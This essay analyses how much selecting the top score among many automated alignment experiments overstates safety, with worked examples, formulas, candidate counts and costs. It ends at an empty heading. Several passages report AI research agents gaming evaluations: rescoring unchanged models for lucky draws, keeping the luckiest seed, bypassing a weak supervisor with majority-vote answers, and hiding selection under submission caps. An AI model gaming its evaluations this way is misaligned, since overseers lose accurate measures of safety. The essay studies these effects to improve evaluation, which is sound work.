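# How much Goodhart to expect from selecting among many automated alignment experiments

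## What goes wrong when the best safety score wins

In automated alignment research, AI agents look for ways to make other AI models behave as people intend. Each agent, called an automated alignment researcher (AAR), proposes a method, runs the experiment, reads the result and tries something else. Agents are cheap and work in parallel, so one run can test hundreds of methods on a single problem. Whoever runs it then keeps the method with the best safety score. But safety scores are imperfect measurements, and the highest of many tends to overstate how safe its method is. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Researchers disagree about how fast the overstatement grows with the number of methods tested.

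### From proposal to winner

The pipeline in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is a good example. It tries to fix one fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in a small open language model. Five agents work in parallel. Each reads a survey of earlier research and a shared leaderboard, picks a method, writes it up and waits for a monitoring model to approve the code. The agent then trains the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate evaluator runs three to five safety tests on the result and returns a single score. The agent posts the score to the leaderboard and starts on its next idea. The agents repeat this for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving, and the best method is then chosen from the leaderboard.

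The number is the headroom closed, meaning how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closes. Zero means the method did no better than the untrained model, 100 percent means a perfect score, and a negative number means training made the score worse.

A candidate is any method, trained model or variant that receives a safety score and could win, and n is the number of candidates. The proxy score is the measured safety score. The true value, which nobody observes directly, is how much the candidate improves the safety property people care about. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best proxy score, the highest of roughly 150, is "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations".

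### Why the winner's error tends to be positive

Write the proxy score as

U = V + E,

where U is the proxy score, V the true value and E the score error, which is whatever separates the two. Now take five invented candidates whose true values are 30, 28, 26, 24 and 22 points of headroom closed. For each candidate, a fair coin decides whether the test reads 5 points too high or 5 points too low. Every candidate's error therefore averages exactly zero. One set of tosses might give this:

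| Candidate | True value V | Score error E | Proxy score U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | −5 | 25 |
| 2 | 28 | −5 | 23 |
| 3 | 26 | +5 | 31 |
| 4 | 24 | +5 | 29 |
| 5 | 22 | −5 | 17 |

Candidate 3 wins with a score of 31, of which 5 points are luck. Its error is positive even though the tosses lowered the five scores by an average of 1 point.

The winner's score is almost always too high in this setup, whatever the draw. The worst candidate with a lucky toss scores 27, and the best candidate with an unlucky toss scores 25, so a lucky candidate wins whenever there is one. The winner's error is negative only if all five coins come up unlucky, which has a 1 in 32 chance. The winner's expected error, called the selection optimism, is therefore 5 × 31/32 − 5 × 1/32, or about 4.7 points.

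Selection optimism depends on how close the candidates' true values are. If candidate 1 had a true value of 50, it would win on every toss, and its error would average zero. The optimism is large when errors are big enough to change the ranking. This is usually the case near the top of a long search, where many candidates are variations on one good idea.

### Noise and systematic error

Score error has two parts that respond to different remedies. Noise changes when someone rescores the same candidate on fresh samples or seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices). Systematic error remains when someone rescores the candidate with the same test or the same judge (a language model that grades outputs).

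Agents exploit noise in the score without being told to. Some agents run by Chen and colleagues resubmitted an unchanged model to get another draw, and one reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an extreme case from an earlier Anthropic project in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. One agent trained under many seeds, kept the model with the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.

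Noise is easy to reduce, since averaging four independent scorings halves its typical size, but each scoring needs fresh questions. If a pipeline gives every candidate the same 200 questions, a candidate may score well because those questions happen to suit it, and running the same set again will not reveal this.

Systematic error is harder to remove. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on the maths problems in the same project, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct. It told the strong model to choose that answer, bypassing the weak supervisor that the experiment was meant to study. Rerunning the experiment doesn't help, because such a method gets an inflated score every time. The researchers caught and disqualified entries of this sort, but Wen and colleagues report that methods that exploited patterns in the maths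 and coding data also did well on out-of-distribution test questions, so a second test won't expose a trick that also works there.

### Which kinds of Goodhart come from choosing

Selecting by score keeps one finished model and discards the rest, whereas training on the score adjusts a model's weights to raise its score. Selection-driven Goodhart is the divergence between proxy score and true value that selection alone produces.

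Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) divides Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, with basketball as the running example:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so picking a high proxy also picks high noise. (Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is shorter.)
- Extremal: at extreme proxy values the usual relation between proxy and goal breaks down. (The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk.)
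- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal. (A person takes up basketball in order to grow taller.)
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, arranges to do well on the proxy. (Hopeful players lie about their height.)

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) make explicit in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that selecting by score is enough to produce regressional and extremal Goodhart. Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene on the system. Garrabrant points out that it disappears when one only picks among algorithms by their test results, because picking does not change how any of them performs. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party. A passive list of candidates contains none, but an AAR that knows how the scoring works could become one, so these pipelines are less protected from adversarial Goodhart than an ordinary comparison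 of algorithms.

Regressional Goodhart is the mild kind. If it is the only effect present, the top scorer is still the best bet, but its score is probably too high and should be adjusted down. A second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's gives a fair estimate of how good the winner is. A held-out test, an evaluation that influenced neither the search nor the choice of winner, works on this principle.

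### Three measures of the divergence

"How bad is the Goodharting?" can refer to any of three quantities, and it is easy to mistake a forecast of one for a forecast of another.

Selection optimism is how far the winner's score overstates its true value. In the coin example, it is 4.7 points. The loss against the best candidate is how far the winner's true value falls below that of the best option on the list. In the coin example, candidate 1 wins 17 times in 32 and the others win 8, 4, 2 and 1 times, so the winner's true value averages 28.4, which is 1.6 points below the best candidate's 30. The winner may also be worse than the starting model. This never happens in the coin example, where even candidate 5 is 22 points better than no training.

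In real experiments too, a higher leaderboard score does not always mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues audited a few of their deception candidates with Petri, a tool in which one language model probes another in invented conversations and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower being safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, the leaderboard's winner 5.7, and a candidate from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4. The winner clearly improved on the untrained model, but its interval overlapped with the middle candidate's, so the audit detected no safety gain between the middle of the leaderboard and the top. The researchers audited only four candidates for each of two faults, and they present the pattern as a question. In another trial, they scored a team on a single test of prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in material that a model processes. The winner closed 70.9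 percent of the headroom on that test. On two related tests that the team had never optimised, it closed 2.0 and −11.9 percent, the negative figure meaning that it did worse than the untrained model.

The three quantities can also grow at different rates as n rises. If all the candidates are equally good, the loss against the best is zero for any n, while selection optimism keeps growing as long as a new candidate can have a larger error than the previous ones.

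Or suppose that each new candidate in the coin example has a 1 percent chance of being a shortcut, with a proxy score of 40 and a true value of −10. A shortcut outscores every ordinary candidate but is worse than the starting model. The chance that a shortcut wins is about 5 percent with 5 candidates, 63 percent with 100, and over 99 percent with 500. The proxy overstates a winning shortcut's value by 50 points at any n, but the chance of selecting one grows with n, and a small run would give little warning of this.

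The best measurements of this kind of growth come from a neighbouring problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had a language model write n answers to a prompt and kept the one that a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, scored highest. A larger reward model stood in for the truth, which let them measure V as well as U. With d defined by d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, so that d² is close to log n − 1 for large n, the true score of the chosen answer followed

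R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. They settled on this form with data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000. The true score rises, peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Doubling d takes an enormous number of extra candidates: if such a curve peaked at n = 100, the winner would fall below the starting model only at around n = 5 million. Meanwhile the proxy score kept going up, very roughly in proportion to d.

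Well-behaved regressional noise could not have produced that peak, because the true score would then rise whenever the proxy score did. Gao and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to extremal Goodhart. They were selecting among single answers, and nobody has shown that trained models on a safety leaderboard follow the same curve.

### The dispute over how fast it grows

In the optimistic case, measurement errors are independent and follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, so selection optimism grows like the square root of log n, where n is the number of candidates. This growth is very slow, since going from 100 candidates to 10,000 multiplies the square root of log n by only 1.41. If this case holds, developers can let agents test a great many methods and mark the winner's score down by a modest, predictable amount.

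The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives the strongest intuition for trusting selection. Suppose 10 percent of training ideas yield an aligned model, and a test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. Training a model to pass the test probably leaves the chance of alignment near 10 percent, because the model can learn to pass without becoming aligned. Drawing ideas at random until one passes raises the chance to 50 percent by Bayes' rule, because aligned models that pass (0.1 × 0.9) are as common as misaligned models that pass (0.9 × 0.1). The chance is the same however many ideas fail first, so on these assumptions a longer search does no additional harm.

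The arithmetic is right, but pipelines depart from its assumptions. The post acknowledges two departures: developers normally want the highest score they can get, whereas the example requires only a pass, and they use earlier scores to decide what to try next. The second is adaptive search, which AARs do continually when they work from a leaderboard. A variant of a high-scoring candidate may well inherit a trick that fools the test, though it will not usually inherit luck that came from fresh samples. The search can therefore drift towards the systematic error and produce more of it.

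A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, gives another reason to doubt independence. Successive runs may differ only in a few settings, and the ideas come from people who talk to one another, so whatever makes one idea fail is likely to make others fail too. On this view, each failed test is also evidence that the remaining ideas are worse than hoped, and the 10 percent figure should be lowered with each failure.

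*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) is more pessimistic still. It argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, that agents with shared weights and training data make correlated errors, and that a flawed metric passes its flaw on to all the research that optimises against it. Reusing one judge across a whole run creates that last problem on a small scale. The paper concerns safety assessments of much more capable systems, however, and gives no growth rate to compare with the square root of log n.

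Correlated errors do not always make selection worse. If a judge gives every candidate the same 10 undeserved points, the ranking does not change, and the winner's score is 10 points too high whether there are 5 candidates or 5,000. The damage that grows with the number of candidates comes from errors that affect only some of them and that a search can find.

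## Counting the candidates

How many such errors a search can find depends on n, the number of candidates that could have won. Teams usually publish the number of submissions, code changes or methods in the paper rather than n, and any of these counts can be too low by a factor of ten or more.

How much a miscount matters depends on the kind of error. In the optimistic case, where selection optimism grows like the square root of log n, correcting n from a reported 150 to a true 300 raises the forecast by only about 7 percent. A miscount matters more when there are rare shortcuts, like those added to the coin example. If they make up one candidate in a thousand, the chance that one wins is 14 percent with 150 candidates and 26 percent with 300.

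### What to count

A useful way to count candidates is to include anything that would have won, or shaped the winner, if it had happened to score high. This includes every valid scored submission and several things that never appear on a leaderboard.

Each seed counts as a candidate when someone keeps only the best one, and so does each hyperparameter setting (a number such as the learning rate, set before training). An agent that trains one method under 16 seeds and submits the best-scoring model has tried 16 candidates. One method that Wen and colleagues describe also trains 16 models under different seeds, but it trims the outliers and combines the remaining predictions. The 16 models count as one candidate because nobody selects among them by score.

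Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved partway through training, work the same way, except that people often choose among them with a test of their own. Chen and colleagues reproduce a proposal from a human researcher who planned to keep the checkpoint that least often contradicted its own beliefs on home-made prompts, and who expected this choice to matter more than any training setting. Such a choice inflates the official score, and so adds to n, only if the home-made test's errors are related to the official test's. If the home-made test uses the official judge or imitates the official questions, choosing on it selects for the same errors before any official scoring. The same applies to proposals that an agent drops after a quick local trial.

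Rescoring an unchanged model increases n only for selection on noise in the score. Chen and colleagues confirmed 26 cases of this among the 1,601 methods they monitored, under 2 percent. The share was much higher in a run by the coding agent Codex described in *TraceML* (2026), a study of how agents develop machine-learning models. Merging consecutive identical versions reduced the run's 1,290 graded code changes to 16 versions. For this run, n is about 16 if the grader always gives the same code the same score, but closer to 1,290 if the score is noisy.

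Runs by other teams count as candidates if the person choosing could have picked their methods. At least one other group has built on the environment from Wen and colleagues. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) has two agents take turns for up to 16 sessions in a simplified version of it, with a tool for scoring their predictions. Those runs don't change n for the original winner, since they could not have replaced it, but they add to n for anyone who later picks the best known method from all sources.

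An idea counts as a candidate only if it was scored or was dropped because of a score. In a side experiment by Chen and colleagues, three teams of eight agents worked on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers), each targeting a different benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453, of which 405 passed the checks on general ability and needless refusals. Each team had its own winner, so counting only the methods that passed, n averages 135 per winner. It would be higher if local trials had weeded out some of the 735 methods that never reached the scorer.

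### How published counts fall short

The most common reason for undercounting candidates is that reports include only the changes that were kept. Several examples come from Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a loop in which a coding agent edits a training script, tests the change and keeps it if the score improves. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly credits 93 automated code changes with speeding up Liquid, Shopify's templating engine. Willison, a software developer, notes on his blog that the 93 came from around 120 experiments. That gap is small, but the O'Reilly article also describes its writer's own overnight run of 40 experiments, in which the agent kept nine changes and discarded 28, and three experiments crashed. Excluding the crashes, n is 37, so counting only the kept changes would understate it by a factor of about four. In Karpathy's own run, described in Fortune (2026),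 the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which makes the factor 35.

Public competitions leave more candidates uncounted. *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (Jiang, 2026) describes Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest to train the best small language model within tight limits. The contest drew roughly 1,000 participants and 2,000 submissions, and the organisers accepted 47 as records. Each submission may be the best of many private attempts that don't appear on any leaderboard.

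Wen and colleagues found that capping official submissions suppressed score-gaming only when the cap was very tight, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical cap, their agents budgeted submissions more carefully and went back to the same tricks. A low official count may therefore mean only that the agents did more of the selection privately.

### The volumes of the two Anthropic studies

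In an April 2026 project, Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a weak model with half a billion parameters and a strong model with 4 billion. The strong model had to learn from the weak one which of two chat replies people prefer. Each agent started from a different research direction and worked in its own sandbox, but they shared findings and code. Their score was the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

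The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and the researchers give no total. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, which describes the released code, lists datasets, baselines and a dashboard but no log of submissions. A rough estimate can be made from the training time. Each fine-tuning run took less than two hours, so agents that only trained, one model at a time, would have trained at least 400 models in 800 hours, or 1,600 if a run took 30 minutes. The number of submissions would be lower because the agents also spent time reading and analysing, but higher if they submitted several sets of predictions from one model. Several hundred to a few thousand submissions seems a fair guess for this team alone. A second team of nine agents, without assigned directions, also optimised its scores on the same dataset, and there were many development runs before either team started.

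Chen and colleagues, in August 2026, are much more open about how many methods they had. They ran five-agent teams on ten faults in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and counted 1,601 methods, or about 160 per fault. The number varied widely between faults. Their analysis of training-set sizes covers 119 methods for power seeking but only 34 for reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The analysis covers at least 77 percent of each fault's methods, so the reward-hacking run had at most about 44. Forecasting from the average would overstate n for reward hacking nearly fourfold.

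The same winning method can also have a different n for each of its scores. For their audits and their tests on larger models, Chen and colleagues took the top three methods on each leaderboard and kept the one that did best on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For that method, n is 3 for the hidden benchmark score and about 150 for the leaderboard score. For the Petri audit score, n is 1 because nobody used the audit to choose a method.

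However, 150 can be too low a count for someone choosing a method from the whole paper. For sycophancy, the researchers ran the main search, three more that restricted the training methods or data, and three that removed parts of the agents' working environment. Each search tried at least 150 methods on the same model and tests. Over the first 150 methods, one of the stripped-down searches closed 29.4 percent of the headroom, compared with 23.3 percent for the full setup. A developer who adopted the 29.4 percent method because of that score would be choosing from all seven searches, which together produced more than 1,000 candidates.

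The same paper includes runs at a much larger scale per candidate. In two of them, twelve agents, each with eight H100 graphics processors (GPUs), spent seven days fine-tuning a model. The run with a 32-billion-parameter model produced 341 submissions, of which 267 passed every check and could have won. The run with a 72-billion-parameter model produced 227, of which 137 were eligible in the same way. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model, and tested just over 50 solutions.

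### Faster and slower searches

The number of experiments other groups run depends mostly on how long each one takes. Karpathy's loop allows five minutes of training per experiment, which let it run 700 in two days. The O'Reilly article mentions that the SkyPilot team ran 910 experiments on 16 GPUs with a scaled-up version. In alignment research, teams of four to six agents have produced a couple of hundred scored submissions in about 16 hours.

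The largest of these searches is in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), where two agents worked on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. In each cycle an agent proposed three to five configurations, and an automatic sweep expanded the promising ones to about 25 by varying learning rates and similar settings. Over 27 days this generated 42,042 configurations. The system skipped duplicates and low-priority configurations and ran 10,469 to completion. Only 1,337 of those have records complete enough for Li's main analyses, so counting only these would understate the number of candidates by a factor of about eight. The system scored all 10,469 on a validation set of about 150 videos, a tenth of the dataset.

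Some searches are slower. The system in *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) ran two to four experiments a day on each of four projects, and a little over 500 in a month. Another 18 percent of its attempts failed in a dry run before training, and those do not count toward n. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), one agent submitted roughly 150 jobs in ten weeks, the longest of which ran for six days. That is about the same n as Chen and colleagues' harness produced in two days.

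### What a candidate costs

The newsletter writer adlrocha estimates in *Auto-research* that a training run of about two hours on eight H100s costs $48, or $3 per GPU-hour. At that rate, half an hour of training on one GPU costs $1.50.

The full cost is higher, because an agent spends time reading, coding and waiting for scores. Five agents working for 48 hours use 240 agent-hours, or 1.5 for each of the 160 methods. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, so each method costs $6 in model use. Keeping a GPU rented throughout would add $4.50, bringing the total to about $10.

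This may be optimistic. Wen and colleagues spent $22 per agent-hour, including GPUs. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents trained a small language model over 104 hours for about $12,000, or $29 per agent-hour. At 1.5 agent-hours per candidate, those rates give $33 and $43 per candidate. Li's experiments, however, averaged under 20 minutes of GPU time, or about $1 each. Including idle time raises that to $3, since the 16 GPUs were training for only 31 percent of the 27 days.

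In the week-long runs, twelve agents with eight GPUs each use 16,128 GPU-hours, or 47 per submission for the smaller model and 71 for the larger. The GPUs cost about $48,000 per run and the agents another $8,000, so each submission costs roughly $165 for the smaller model and $250 for the larger. These figures exclude the audit, which put every checkpoint through 548 conversations with another language model. Each 10 cents per conversation would add about $55 per checkpoint.

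The last row of the table is a hypothetical case in which a candidate occupies eight GPUs and one agent for three days because the failure shows up only in long tasks.

| Type of candidate | Price each | $100,000 buys | $10 million buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30-minute training run, one GPU | $10 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Week-long run, 32-billion-parameter model | $165 | 600 | 60,000 |
| Week-long run, 72-billion-parameter model | $250 | 400 | 40,000 |
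| Three-day agentic trial, eight GPUs | $2,000 | 50 | 5,000 |

The large numbers in the first row are physically feasible. Running a million candidates at 1.5 hours each would take a year with about 170 agents and as many GPUs.

### What raises n and what holds it down

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could work in parallel and compress months of research into hours. A thousand agents at Chen and colleagues' pace would score 32,000 candidates in 48 hours, for a little over $300,000. Human labour hardly limits the number of candidates, because an agent costs $4 an hour, against $150 for the researchers Chen and colleagues hired, and a method can be selected on its score before anyone reads it. Anthropic is already trying such searches on its own frontier models, as in the work on the early Claude Opus 4.8, though n there was only about 50.

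The number of candidates does not grow in proportion to spending, however. *Athanor* concludes that once agents can run experiments smoothly, the clearest limit is the diversity of their ideas. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) compares automated research systems on budgets of up to a billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). It reports that 98 percent of the final 1,500 sessions made no tool calls. An agent that calls no tools runs no experiments, so those sessions used up budget and added almost nothing to n.

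In the week-long run on the smaller model, the winning submission came 15 hours before the end, and none of the 41 later submissions beat it. On the larger model, the winner came 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it. A team that noticed the plateau might have stopped early to save money. But once the team has scored the later submissions, it should count them in n, because any of them could have won.

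The kind of failure being studied limits the number of candidates most. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because their tests were short and static. They warn that harder failures may appear only during agentic work over days, and may need many long runs to observe reliably. They propose training a forecaster to predict which experiments are worth running. That would reduce the number of full experiments, but it could also hide some of the selection. A forecaster trained on past scores will favour whatever those scores wrongly rewarded, and the ideas it rejects are much like proposals dropped after a local trial.

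I expect the number of candidates, n, to keep rising where a half-hour test can reveal the fault, because experiments getting easier to run will matter more than their cost. If a fault takes days to show, cost will probably keep n in the tens or hundreds per run.

### A range for n

The following values are for the number of candidates behind one winner on one safety score.

| Scope | Low | Working value | High |
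| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run | 50 | 200 | 10,000 |
| One lab-year | 500 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| One shared benchmark | 2,000 | 20,000 | 1 million |

The figures for one run are based on actual counts. The low value matches the search on the early Claude Opus 4.8 and the reward-hacking run. The working value is Chen and colleagues' average of 160 plus a margin for seeds, checkpoints and local trials. The high value comes from Li's search and is realistic for an alignment pipeline only if training takes little compute and an automatic sweep generates many variants of each idea.

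The lab-year figure depends on a guess about spending. A lab that spends $1 million a year on half-hour candidates gets 100,000 of them. If it divides them among ten faults with separate leaderboards, each winner is chosen from 10,000, because methods for reducing deception are not ranked against methods for reducing sycophancy. If it spends the same budget on models of 32 to 72 billion parameters, it gets about 500 candidates per fault. To select from a million candidates, a lab would have to spend $10 million on half-hour candidates and rank them all by a single score.

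The count for a shared benchmark is the least certain. The low value is 2,000, the number of submissions to Parameter Golf. If each submission had ten private attempts behind it, the count would be 20,000. Twenty papers would reach the same count if each tried 1,000 methods on the same tests, as Chen and colleagues did for sycophancy. A hundred labs with 10,000 candidates each would bring the total to a million. These counts apply only while everyone uses the same questions. New questions restart the count for noise from the old ones, but if the judge stays the same, methods that earlier searches selected because they fooled it keep their advantage.

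## Computing the Gaussian forecast

In the optimistic case, forecasting selection optimism requires only three numbers: n, the spread of the candidates' true values, and the typical size of their score errors. A few lines of arithmetic then give the winner's expected score, its expected true value, and the gap between them.

### Deriving the winner's expected error

We measure true value relative to the average candidate, so a true value of 10 means 10 points better than average. We assume that the true values V are Gaussian with standard deviation s_V (roughly, the typical distance from the average), that the score errors E are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s_E, and that all the values and errors are independent of one another.

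The sum of two independent Gaussian quantities is also Gaussian, and its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of their variances. The proxy score U = V + E therefore has standard deviation √(s_V² + s_E²).

The winner has the highest of n such scores. Let m_n be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is the Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's expected score is then

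m_n · √(s_V² + s_E²).

The remaining step is to find how much of this is error. Under these assumptions any score divides, on average, in proportion to the two variances. If the true values have four times the variance of the errors, a candidate that scores 10 points above average is typically 8 points better than average and 2 points lucky. Gao and colleagues use the same rule to describe regressional Goodhart in reward models. It holds for the winner too, because the other candidates' scores reveal nothing more about the winner's luck to someone who already knows its score. Multiplying the expected score by each share gives

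expected true value = m_n · s_V² / √(s_V² + s_E²)

selection optimism = m_n · s_E² / √(s_V² + s_E²).

If the test flatters every candidate by the same amount, that amount comes on top.

### How fast the expected maximum grows

The forecast depends on n only through m_n. The table compares m_n with the usual approximation, √(2 ln n).

| n | m_n | √(2 ln n) | Shortcut too high by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
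| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 8% |

The shortcut gives too high a value for any number of candidates a real pipeline could reach. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, when the correct value is 1.03.

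The expected maximum of n standard Gaussian draws is at most √(2 ln n), and an appendix to *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) has a short proof. For any positive number δ, each draw x gives a term e^(δx), which averages e^(δ²/2). The largest of the n terms can't exceed their sum, so it averages at most n·e^(δ²/2). The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so taking logarithms and dividing by δ shows that the expected maximum is at most (ln n)/δ + δ/2. This bound is tightest when δ = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). The proof doesn't assume independence, so the same bound holds for correlated Gaussian scores.

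The shortcut also grows too slowly. Between n = 10 and n = 10,000 it doubles, while m_n rises by a factor of 2.5. Someone who measures the optimism in a small run and scales it up by the square root of log n will therefore underestimate the optimism in a large run.

For other values of n, a spreadsheet's inverse normal function gives m_n accurately enough. The value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability 0.625/n is within 0.02 of m_n for every n in the table. At n = 150, m_n is 2.65.

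### Why the variance ratio matters more than n

Suppose the candidates' true values have a standard deviation of 10 points of headroom closed. The table gives the forecast for a fairly accurate test (s_E = 5) and a noisy one (s_E = 20). All figures are points above the average candidate, except the last two columns, which are differences.

| s_E | n | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Selection optimism | Loss against the best candidate |
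| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 150 | 29.6 | 23.7 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 43.1 | 34.4 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 150 | 59.2 | 11.8 | 47.4 | 14.6 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 86.1 | 17.2 | 68.9 | 21.3 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 150 to 10,000 raises the selection optimism by 45 percent, while switching from the accurate test to the noisy one multiplies it by eight. A lab would need about 10^99 candidates to get an eightfold increase by adding candidates alone.

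In this model, test error accounts for 20 percent of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate with the accurate test and 80 percent with the noisy one, regardless of n. The winner's true value also keeps rising on average as n grows, and someone who knows the variance ratio can mark down the measured lead by the right fraction. These results are the core of the optimistic argument, but they depend on the Gaussian assumption, which can't hold exactly for a score that stops at 100 percent.

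Even in this model, scores are a poor guide to the order of the best candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when true values and errors are both Gaussian, the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers falls very slowly towards zero as the top group gets narrower. With heavier-tailed errors, it can turn negative. In the example with the accurate test, the correlation is 0.89 across all candidates but only 0.53 within the top 1 percent. With the noisy test, it drops from 0.45 to 0.15, so choosing between first and fifth place by score is close to guessing.

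The formulas also help a team decide whether to use its scorings on more candidates or on more accurate scores. Suppose it can run 600 scorings, and training takes little compute. It could score 600 candidates once each, or score 150 candidates four times each on fresh questions, which halves s_E. With the accurate test, scoring 600 candidates once gives the better winner, with an expected true value of 27.6 against 25.7. With the noisy test, scoring 150 candidates four times is better, at 18.7 against 13.8. Repeated scoring also reduces the selection optimism, from 6.9 to 1.6 points with the accurate test and from 55 to 19 with the noisy one.

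### Estimating the two standard deviations

Repeated measurements can separate the spread of V from that of E. The simplest procedure is to pick perhaps 20 candidates at random from the leaderboard and score each again on fresh questions. The differences between scores for the same candidate show how large the noise is. Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of all the leaderboard scores leaves the variance of everything that persists from one scoring to the next. If the scores have a variance of 125 and the noise has a variance of 25, then s_E is 5 and s_V is at most 10.

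The random choice matters because luck has inflated the top candidates' first scores, which will tend to drop on the second scoring. A team that wants to re-score the leaders should ignore their original scores.

An even quicker method is to score a random set of candidates twice, using different questions, and correlate the two sets of scores. If noise is the only error, the correlation equals s_V²/(s_V² + s_E²), the share of the variance in scores that is real. Neither method is very precise with small samples. Scoring 20 candidates twice estimates the noise variance only to within about a third, so a forecast of 5.9 points could easily be off by 2.

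Re-scoring one trained model measures only the noise in scoring, while retraining the method under a new seed and then scoring it also includes luck in training. Suppose the first gives a standard deviation of 4 points and the second gives 5. If a lab plans to deploy the winning model itself, the effect of that luck is real and belongs in V, so s_E is 4 and the forecast for 150 candidates is 3.8 points. If it plans to reuse the method on another model, as Chen and colleagues did when they applied winning methods to larger models, the benefit of a lucky seed won't carry over, so s_E is 5 and the forecast is 5.9 points.

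The logs already contain some of this information. All candidates usually answer the same questions, and luck that they share doesn't affect which one wins. Hu and Tang therefore estimate the noise by comparing pairs of candidates question by question to see how often they differ. If two equally good candidates disagree on a fraction q of N right-or-wrong questions, the noise variance that matters for ranking is q/(2N) for each.

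The worst mistake is to treat all the variance that persists across re-scoring as true value. Re-scoring with the same judge measures only noise, so systematic error ends up in the estimate of s_V. Suppose that, in the example, half of the persistent variance of 100 comes from traits that raise the judge's score without making a candidate safer. The true s_V² is then 50 and s_E² is 75, and the selection optimism at n = 150 is 17.8 points, three times the forecast from noise alone. Without a second test whose errors are unrelated to the judge's, the forecast is best read as a lower estimate.

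### Testing the formula on language models

Hu and Tang compared the Gaussian forecast with real selection. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school maths problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored candidates on 600 held-out questions, which gave a good estimate of their true value.

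With 16 questions, between 1 and 51 percent of the best version's lead over the average of its round was real, depending on the model and task. The Gaussian formula predicted this share with an average error of about 6 percentage points across nine settings and question sets of 8 to 256. Its predictions tended to be too high where a few rewrites were disastrous, because those rewrites give the distribution of true values a longer tail than a bell curve has.

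That comparison used variances measured in the same runs. A harder test used variances from a separate pilot to predict how far the first accepted rewrite in each loop would overstate its gain. Over 72 such rewrites, the predicted and observed averages were 9.0 and 9.1 points with 16 questions, 3.8 and 3.2 with 64, and 1.3 and 0.1 with 256. The averages agree well, but the forecasts for individual settings were several points off. In one, the forecast was 7.0 points and the actual overstatement was 12.9.

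These results are good evidence for dividing a score in proportion to the variances. They provide little evidence about growth with n, because every winner came from only four candidates.

The test also shows why a rule that accepts only improvements needs its own forecast. If a rewrite is truly worse than the current instruction by one standard deviation of the noise, the error in its score averages zero before selection. The loop accepts the rewrite only when that error is large enough to hide the gap, and Hu and Tang calculate that the error then averages 1.53 standard deviations. A loop that generates mostly bad rewrites can therefore report a series of gains while its instruction gets worse.

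### Correcting the winner's score

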